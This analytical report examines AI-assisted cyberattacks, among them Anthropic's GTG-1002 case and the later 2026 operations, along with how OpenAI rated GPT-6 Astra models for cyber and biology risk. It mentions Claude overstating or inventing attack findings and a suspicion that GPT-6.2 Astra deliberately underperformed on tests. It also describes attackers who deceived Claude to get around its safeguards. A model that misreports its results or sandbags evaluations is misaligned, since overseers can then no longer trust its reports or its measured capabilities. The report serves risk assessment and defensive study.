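Developers can study the adversaries they catch as well as imagine them in advance. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run software, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and said that the Chinese state sponsored it.

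The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it had identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. They ran Claude inside their own software, which kept track of each attack and connected the model to widely available security-testing tools. People made the main decisions, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own.

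| Stage | Claude | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Chose them |
| Studying the target | Mapped systems and looked for weaknesses | Very little |
| Breaking in | Wrote and tested the exploit | Approved the attack |
| Spreading through the network | Collected and tested login credentials | Approved their use |
| Taking data | Searched, extracted and sorted it | Approved what to take |

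In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator reviewed the result in two to ten minutes.

The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the volume, speed and pattern of requests to Claude, so the figure probably leaves out much of the work people did elsewhere, such as building the software around the model. It also doesn't measure uplift, since a well-resourced state group could presumably have broken into some of the 30 organisations without Claude.

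Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work or by presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false credential fails as soon as someone tries it, so this kind of error probably slowed the group more than it endangered the campaign.

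### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations recognise the same attacker. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that defenders therefore could not tell whether they had also been victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made a similar point. According to CyberScoop, he also objected that existing tools could already do what the report described.

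Other critics doubted that the model had been so autonomous. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information but got no answer, according to a copy of its article on Digitpatrox.

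Beaumont's point about existing tools is consistent with Anthropic's report that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source ones. The dispute is over how much the model did by itself. Indicators of compromise could help confirm that the intrusions happened, but they would not settle the dispute. To settle it, someone independent would have to read the records of the group's sessions with Claude, as Tentler suggested.

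Anthropic has since published more detail. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three of its staff (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), describes how Claude used stolen keys to move through one victim's cloud systems and prepared tens of thousands of internal records for removal. According to the paper, a person directed the final download. These details make the account more specific, but they still come from Anthropic. For several later cases, Anthropic did publish indicators that outsiders can check.

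### What attackers ask models to do

Guru and colleagues also analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or disabling defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware or other attack tools | 69% |
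| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised system | 55.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers wanted help with preparation. Far fewer used Claude to move through a network, which is a large part of what cyber ranges test. GTG-1002 did use Claude for this, so the lower number doesn't mean that models are bad at it. Many of the attackers may never have got inside a network, or may have preferred their own tools once inside.

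GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of less dangerous accounts used about as many as it did. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because it used software that let Claude carry out one stage after another. Testing each technique separately would not have revealed this difference.

Recorded cases also show which work attackers still do themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. Evaluators usually give the model a target and a goal, so their tests do not measure how well it could choose them itself.

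Attackers also use methods that evaluators may not think to include in a threat model. Several groups stole other companies' access to AI services and used it to run their attacks. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that such thefts sometimes cost a victim more than $100,000 in a day. A profile that assumes a poor attacker has a small computing budget could therefore be badly wrong.

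### What the records leave out

Records of abuse include only the attackers whom someone detected. Suppose 100 careless groups and 100 careful ones misuse a model, and its developer detects half of the careless groups but only 5% of the careful ones. The records will then contain 50 careless groups and five careful ones. Anyone who treated them as representative would conclude that 91% of attackers are careless, when the true figure is 50%.

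Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November, but by its own description it counts published reports, not attacks. Two or more independent publishers had reported only 57 of its 289 cases.

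Anthropic is also reporting on itself. It can see only how people use Claude, and it chooses which cases to publish. It says the cases in its September report are its most notable ones, not typical misuse. It has commercial reasons both to appear vigilant and to avoid embarrassment, so its selection could overstate or understate misuse. WDBO, a news outlet, notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn.

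The greatest weakness is that the most catastrophic uses may be too rare to appear. Even if none of the 832 accounts had attempted a catastrophic attack, the true share could be as high as 0.36%, or about one account in 280, by the rule of three used to forecast rare outputs. That calculation also assumes a random sample, but Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. Dangerous requests do sometimes appear, and WDBO reports that one user asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. But a request is little evidence of whether the user could have succeeded.

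### Finding the expensive stages

Despite these gaps, records can help evaluators decide what to test. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method. The researchers derived seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware, from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and data on other incidents. They then divided the attacks into seven stages and asked where AI would cut the attacker's cost most.

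To estimate the costs, ten Google security experts studied 13 major attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry. For each stage, they estimated how many days a typical Google specialist would need to repeat it without AI, and what else they would have to buy. The DeepMind team counted any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck, so a bottleneck in this sense doesn't necessarily stop most attackers.

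The table below applies the average shares to an invented attack costing $100,000. Model A makes exploitation 90% cheaper, and model B makes weaponisation 50% cheaper.

| Stage | Without AI | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: studying the target | $19,000 | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| Weaponisation: preparing the attack tools | $36,000 | $36,000 | $18,000 |
| Delivery: getting them to the target | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
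| Exploitation: using a weakness to get in | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Installation: securing lasting access | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Command and control: directing the tools remotely | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Actions on objectives: stealing data or causing damage | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $91,000 | $82,000 |

Model A would look more impressive on a test of breaking into systems, but model B saves the attacker twice as much money. A budget of $1 million pays for ten attacks without AI, about 11 with model A and about 12 with model B. Even if a model made weaponisation free, each attack would still cost $64,000, so the same budget would pay for only about 1.6 times as many attacks as without AI.

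These shares are rough. The SolarWinds attack alone raised the average for the last stage from 11% to 17.6%. The estimates also assume a skilled attacker, and a novice may be unable to complete some stages however much they spend. Cost is therefore most useful for judging how many more attacks a capable group could afford, while the chance of completing each stage matters more for a novice.

Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, on 50 puzzles that matched the bottlenecks. It solved 11, with success rates of 40% on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and that evaluators had paid too little attention to evasion.

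Anthropic's data fits both the cost estimates and the warning about evasion. Preparing attack tools was the most expensive stage in those estimates, and 69% of the banned accounts used Claude to develop such tools. Even more used it to get around defences. This agreement is some evidence for both because the data came from different companies, although requests for malware may be easier to detect than other kinds of misuse.

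DeepMind's result for gathering information was soon out of date. Six months after it was published, GTG-1002 had Claude studying targets with almost no human guidance. Tests based on past attempts also miss whatever those attempts didn't include. For instance, none of the seven kinds of attack covers the theft of AI access. DeepMind plans to keep updating its list, which should help, but it can't use the records to design a test for an attack that hasn't yet appeared in them.

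### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's September report describes operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Operation | Reported scale | What the attackers used Claude for |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted | Phishing, data theft and rebuilding malware that security software had detected |
| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searching for unknown software flaws, with more than a dozen possible finds in a month |
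| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Reconnaissance, writing exploits and building a search engine for stolen personal data |
| A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data from about 200 customers of one software company | Nearly all the work of extracting login tokens from more than 40 organisations |

Outside evidence supports part of this account. Microsoft had described GTG-20006's method of attacking hotel guests two months earlier.

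In November, Google reported a more automated operation. Its analysts believe Russian-speaking hackers carried out the first attack with no human involved at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The hackers' system, which Google calls exploit_agent, studies newly released security updates, works out which flaw each one fixes, then writes an exploit and launches it.

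In the passage Otto quotes, Google makes the narrower claim that attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed. It held data stolen from victims, but that does not show which intrusions the system completed alone. Help Net Security adds that the settings contained a note describing the system as a "pilot".

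The same month, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source system that attackers had used since at least August. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the bureau said ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. This is a government judgement that AI is helping novices, though not a measurement of how much.

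### How the predictions held up

Anthropic's 2026 cases support DeepMind's conclusion about speed and scale. Anthropic says none of them depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used familiar methods such as phishing and stolen credentials, but one person could now attack dozens of organisations, and some breaches took only two or three hours. The NCSC's 2025 forecast that AI would leave defenders less time to respond to known flaws also looks right, since exploit_agent shortens that time.

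Before discovering GTG-1002, Anthropic had found in its own tests that cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. Even so, Anthropic said it was struck by how quickly those capabilities had appeared in real attacks at scale.

Tests of models working alone were a poorer guide to what attackers could do with an imperfect model. The cyber operations in the September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos. Opus 4.6 never completed the attack when AISI tested it on a simulated company network. In the real operations, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and could move on when a target proved too difficult.

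The risk of detection has also deterred attackers less than evaluators might expect. OpenAI thought that needing hundreds of attempts would probably deter a stealthy attacker, but Google found that the new attack systems "trade stealth for velocity". A criminal who tries many poorly monitored organisations may not mind setting off alarms at some of them. The lack of defenders in AISI's ranges therefore matters less when assessing the threat from opportunistic criminals than from spies who need to remain undetected for months.

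The records also cover attacks on many different organisations, which repeated runs on one simulated network cannot do. GTG-50029 got into at least a third of its 42 targets. The hacktivist chose whom to attack and may have favoured easy targets, so this is not a success rate for organisations in general. But attackers normally choose their targets, so the figure may be a better guide to this kind of threat than a perfect score on a single network.

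Models still produce false results, as Claude did for GTG-1002. After security updates for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. Many were probably AI-generated, and defenders had to spend time checking them.

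## The risk ratings of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI must judge from test results how dangerous a model could be before releasing it. In September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. In November, according to passages quoted by thezvi, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High, one level down, for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

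### What High and Critical mean

The levels come from OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. The table paraphrases the 2025 edition.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
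| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a dangerous biological agent from start to finish when connected to laboratory equipment |

All four definitions describe real-world abilities without mentioning test scores, so they don't go out of date when a benchmark does. But someone has to decide what the scores imply about abilities that nobody can safely test, and words such as "many", "hardened" and "meaningful" leave a lot to that person's judgement.

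For biology, OpenAI also sets indicative thresholds, which are scores that count towards a High rating but don't decide it. GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released in October to approved biology organisations, shows how sensitive such a threshold can be to refusals. It has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives both models' results on a test of hazardous biological knowledge with an indicative threshold of 80%.

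| Result | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score without credit for refusals | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Score with refusals counted as correct | Not reported | 85.0% |

Whether GPT-Rosalind-6 is above the threshold depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. OpenAI counts them as correct answers because safety training may hide a model's knowledge. The 15-point difference between two models with the same parameters suggests that refusals can hide much of what a model knows. But the adjusted score is an upper bound, since the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. With this adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI rated it High.

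### Known flaws, recent flaws and real systems

OpenAI has published no equivalent score for Critical in cybersecurity. Its evidence on GPT-6 Astra consists of several tests that measure different things.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit recently disclosed flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |
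| CyScenarioBench | Carry out attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | Attack real software and hardware | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | Attack real software and hardware | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | Attack real software and hardware | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | Attack real software and hardware | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without its production safeguards, so the scores measure capability alone. The perfect score on ExploitBench means that the benchmark is saturated, and it may partly reflect memorization, because the flaws were already public. ExploitGym still has room for progress, and the improvement there was a much less striking 12 points.

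To deal with the memory problem, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the test, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary on an Italian website, lists the scores. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, but memory may not explain the whole drop, since the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 3.4 times as often on the same flaws, though its later training might have included disclosures of some of them. Because 39% of 20 is not a whole number, the score must average repeated attempts or give partial credit. The sample is also small, with only 20 flaws in one program.

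During that test, GPT-6 Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in an exploit. This is closer to the definition of Critical than any of the scores, because the definition requires a model to find flaws as well as exploit them.

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested vulnerability discovery more systematically. Its FrontierCyber tests give the model a goal and a piece of current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device.

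Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very good. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on both of those groups than on the Easy one. Both models failed every Elite challenge, but that result should therefore be read with some caution too, especially since the Elite group must have been small. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, GPT-5.6 Sol's 34 successes came from at least 195 challenges in the other groups, leaving at most 31 Elite challenges. Zero successes out of 31 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%.

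On a separate set of short tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. GPT-6 Astra may be less of an advance for an attacker who has to stay hidden than its other results suggest.

Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with a Critical rating, because both parts of the definition refer to hardened targets.

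### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI reached the rating in two steps. In August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, but stressed that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its parameters and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

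On 1 September, OpenAI went further and said that GPT-6 Astra met the definition. Besides the benchmark results, it cited tests led by security experts on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On the browser, the model combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

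These results answer part of Irregular's objection. Irregular had turned off the sandbox for its browser test, so the flaw that GPT-6 Astra found there would not have been enough to take over an ordinary computer. OpenAI's experts saw the model get past the sandbox. They may have used more time or computing power, or guided the model more closely, which would explain why the two teams reached different conclusions. OpenAI's post does not say how much the experts helped, which matters because the definition requires the model to work without human intervention.

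The requirement of "many" is harder to meet. The expert tests covered one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's discoveries in other products show breadth but not success against the best defences. The public evidence from September is therefore stronger for a large jump in capability than for the exact wording of the definition. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded on Zero Energy, which strengthened the case for the other part of the definition, on whole attacks, although a setup error had let the model start further inside the network than intended.

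The main question for GPT-6.2 Astra was whether it had gone further beyond the threshold. Outside evidence was again mixed. AISI placed the model at the frontier, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi.

OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical. A High rating requires strong safeguards before deployment, and a Critical rating also requires them during development and internal use. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past the model, OpenAI adds classifiers, monitoring and stricter rules for suspicious accounts. At launch, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

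### Biology beyond known answers

In biology, High and Critical differ largely in novelty. A model can help a novice with a known threat by explaining what experts already know, but to help an expert develop a new threat, it must provide something no textbook contains. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) therefore separates the tests for High from those for Critical, and adds further assessments for information. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the High tests and slightly higher overall on the Critical ones.

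In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) highlights several new tests. In one of them, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support it. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have seen the answers in training.

This kind of prediction saves laboratory work. Suppose one idea in ten would succeed, and a model recommends 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. About 31% of its recommendations would succeed, so a researcher would need roughly three experiments per success instead of ten. But 21 results are too few to measure this ability precisely. If each result counted as one yes-or-no prediction, a model would have to get at least 15 right to do significantly better than guessing. Results from the same academic may also resemble one another,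 which makes the effective sample even smaller.

EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new computational methods in biology, such as a way to predict how stable a protein is. OpenAI checks how accurately each method predicts results it withheld, and grades the method's novelty separately. Both grades are needed because a model could score well on accuracy by copying the best existing method, or on novelty by proposing strange ideas that do not work.

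For the third test, Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to run several weeks of laboratory work in a simulation. The model had to change the DNA of three harmless organisms, which meant designing the experiment, operating instruments, handling samples, recovering from mistakes and interpreting the data. It received no guidance after the start, but the simulated facility was advanced and well equipped.

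Sequitur found large improvements, according to thezvi. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concern on this test, so the model could not have crossed one, however much it improved. Running a new test before deciding what the scores mean is reasonable. But the longer OpenAI waits, the more the threshold will depend on how its own models have already performed, and OpenAI could easily set it just above the latest model's score. A simulated laboratory also goes wrong only in ways that its designers thought to include, whereas the novices in Active Site's trial failed for many different reasons.

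SecureBio's independent tests, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), showed no general jump either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on questions about human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge.

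The blogger thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the biology tests and deliberately underperformed. This is possible, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the earlier model could underperform without detection when OpenAI told it to. But a model that had barely improved in biology would get much the same scores. Deliberate underperformance also does not easily explain Sequitur's results, unless the model did not recognise that simulation as a test, or recognised it but did not underperform.

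### Looking for ideas that nobody should publish

OpenAI also tested for new threats more directly. It asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without refusals would reveal sensitive information about existing or new biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for dangerous ideas. Their overall verdict, quoted by Turner, was that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or new.

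The verdict is reassuring about that kind of user, but less so about the Critical threshold, which concerns an expert developing a new threat with the model's help. An expert could supply the missing idea and ask the model to criticise or improve it, much as participants in Gupta and colleagues' study revised a plan they had already written. Open-ended prompts would not show how well the model does this.

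Novelty is hard to test for any user because there is no answer key for an idea that nobody has had before. Graders can only compare the idea with what they know, so they may mistake an obscure published idea for a new one or dismiss a good idea because it looks odd. They can check whether an idea works on harmless tasks like those in EUREKA-Bench, but testing an idea for a new biological threat would mean creating the danger.

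A short exercise may also miss a model's best ideas if those ideas are rare. If one suggestion in 1,000 is both new and workable, two experts who read 50 suggestions between them would have about a 5% chance of seeing one. An attacker who generated thousands would get several, although a novice could not tell which they were.

OpenAI kept the experiment in a secure environment and did not publish the findings, because they could draw attention to harmful ideas. Even a poor suggestion from the model carries this risk, since an expert's explanation of why it would fail may help a reader correct it. Withholding the details seems right, but it means outsiders cannot check the conclusion. OpenAI could publish more without revealing any ideas, such as the number of prompts, the scale the experts used and how often they agreed. A government institute could examine the rest in private.

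Anthropic similarly distinguishes between known chemical and biological weapons, covered by its CB-1 threshold, and new ones, covered by CB-2. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2.

These two findings are compatible, because a skilled group can benefit greatly from faster and more reliable work on a known weapon. In the hypothetical four-step plan, a model that improved a single step raised the practised group's chance of success from 7% to 66%, and the plan didn't have to include anything new. A model can therefore stay below CB-2 and still add a lot of risk. OpenAI's definitions have a similar gap for expert work on known threats, since High refers to novices and known threats, while the part of Critical about human users refers to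 experts and new threats.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The main argument for acting on such uncertain judgements is that one possible mistake would do much more harm than the other. Suppose that overlooking a Critical model would do 50 times as much damage as applying the strongest safeguards unnecessarily. If the safeguards work, they are worth having once the chance that the model is Critical exceeds about 2%. OpenAI reasoned similarly before the Astra models. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology because the model might help a novice cause severe harm, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) again used the word "treating" for its High ratings in biology and cybersecurity.

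OpenAI expected GPT-6 Astra's precautionary safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Precaution also makes the ratings harder to interpret. A High rating may mean that the model has shown a dangerous ability, or only that OpenAI could not rule it out, and a reader comparing two models needs to know which it means.

Critics are more worried about the standards behind the ratings. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies contained words such as "severe" with no way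 to measure them, or used "may consider" for steps as drastic as a pause.

SaferAI's criteria came from a risk framework that its own staff had helped to write, and they measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct. OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of how it behaves than the wording of its policy. The policies have also changed since 2025. But vague wording still matters because laws now refer to these documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to do what it considers appropriate.

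The companies also rate their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Neither group is independent of OpenAI. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk for biology in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers after the release. New evidence may have justified the lower rating, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing it whether OpenAI was correcting the rating or making a commercial decision.

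Outside testers provide a partial check on OpenAI's ratings. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's separate biological filters off, refused only 2.1% of requests on a test of evading DNA suppliers' safety checks. Earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. When switched on, the filters had blocked the requests throughout, but a user might get around the filters. The assessment took 18 days from first access to final report, and OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio chose its own methods and published its results, but OpenAI still decided the rating.

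OpenAI can also change the definitions. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI promised to rewrite its framework with stricter safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments in earlier revisions without clearly explaining why. They recommend that companies publish and justify every change, which would let readers see whether a model passed because it was safer or because the company had changed the threshold.

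### Replacing judgement with numbers

Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the probability and severity of harm they will accept, and to tie test results to that limit. For example, a company could commit in advance to a particular level of protection if a model exceeds a particular score. To do this, it would need a way to convert scores into expected harm.

SaferAI attempted such a conversion in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The paper models nine different cyberattacks, divides each into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and uses AI models' scores on two cyber benchmarks as inputs. Human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, estimated how a given score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. A simulation then drew many random values from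 those estimates and combined them into a range of possible outcomes.

The invented figures below show the basic calculation, without the uncertainty.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $144 million |

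None of the changes looks large, but together they nearly triple the damage. The calculation also lets a critic who doubts the result dispute the number of groups or the success rate specifically, whereas a rating that a company reached "all together" is difficult to dispute.

The least reliable step is going from benchmark scores to the other quantities. Hardly any data show how many more people attack, or how much more often they succeed, when a model's score rises by ten points, so the experts have to guess. Small errors in their guesses multiply, so if the estimated increases in the number of groups, the number of attacks and the success rate could each be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the change in damage could be anything from a 15% fall to nearly a tenfold rise. Errors in opposite directions would often cancel out, but experts who share a mistaken assumption will tend to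 err in the same direction on all three.

The method would also work poorly with a saturated benchmark. If it used ExploitBench, which is saturated, every model more capable than GPT-6 Astra would appear to carry the same risk.
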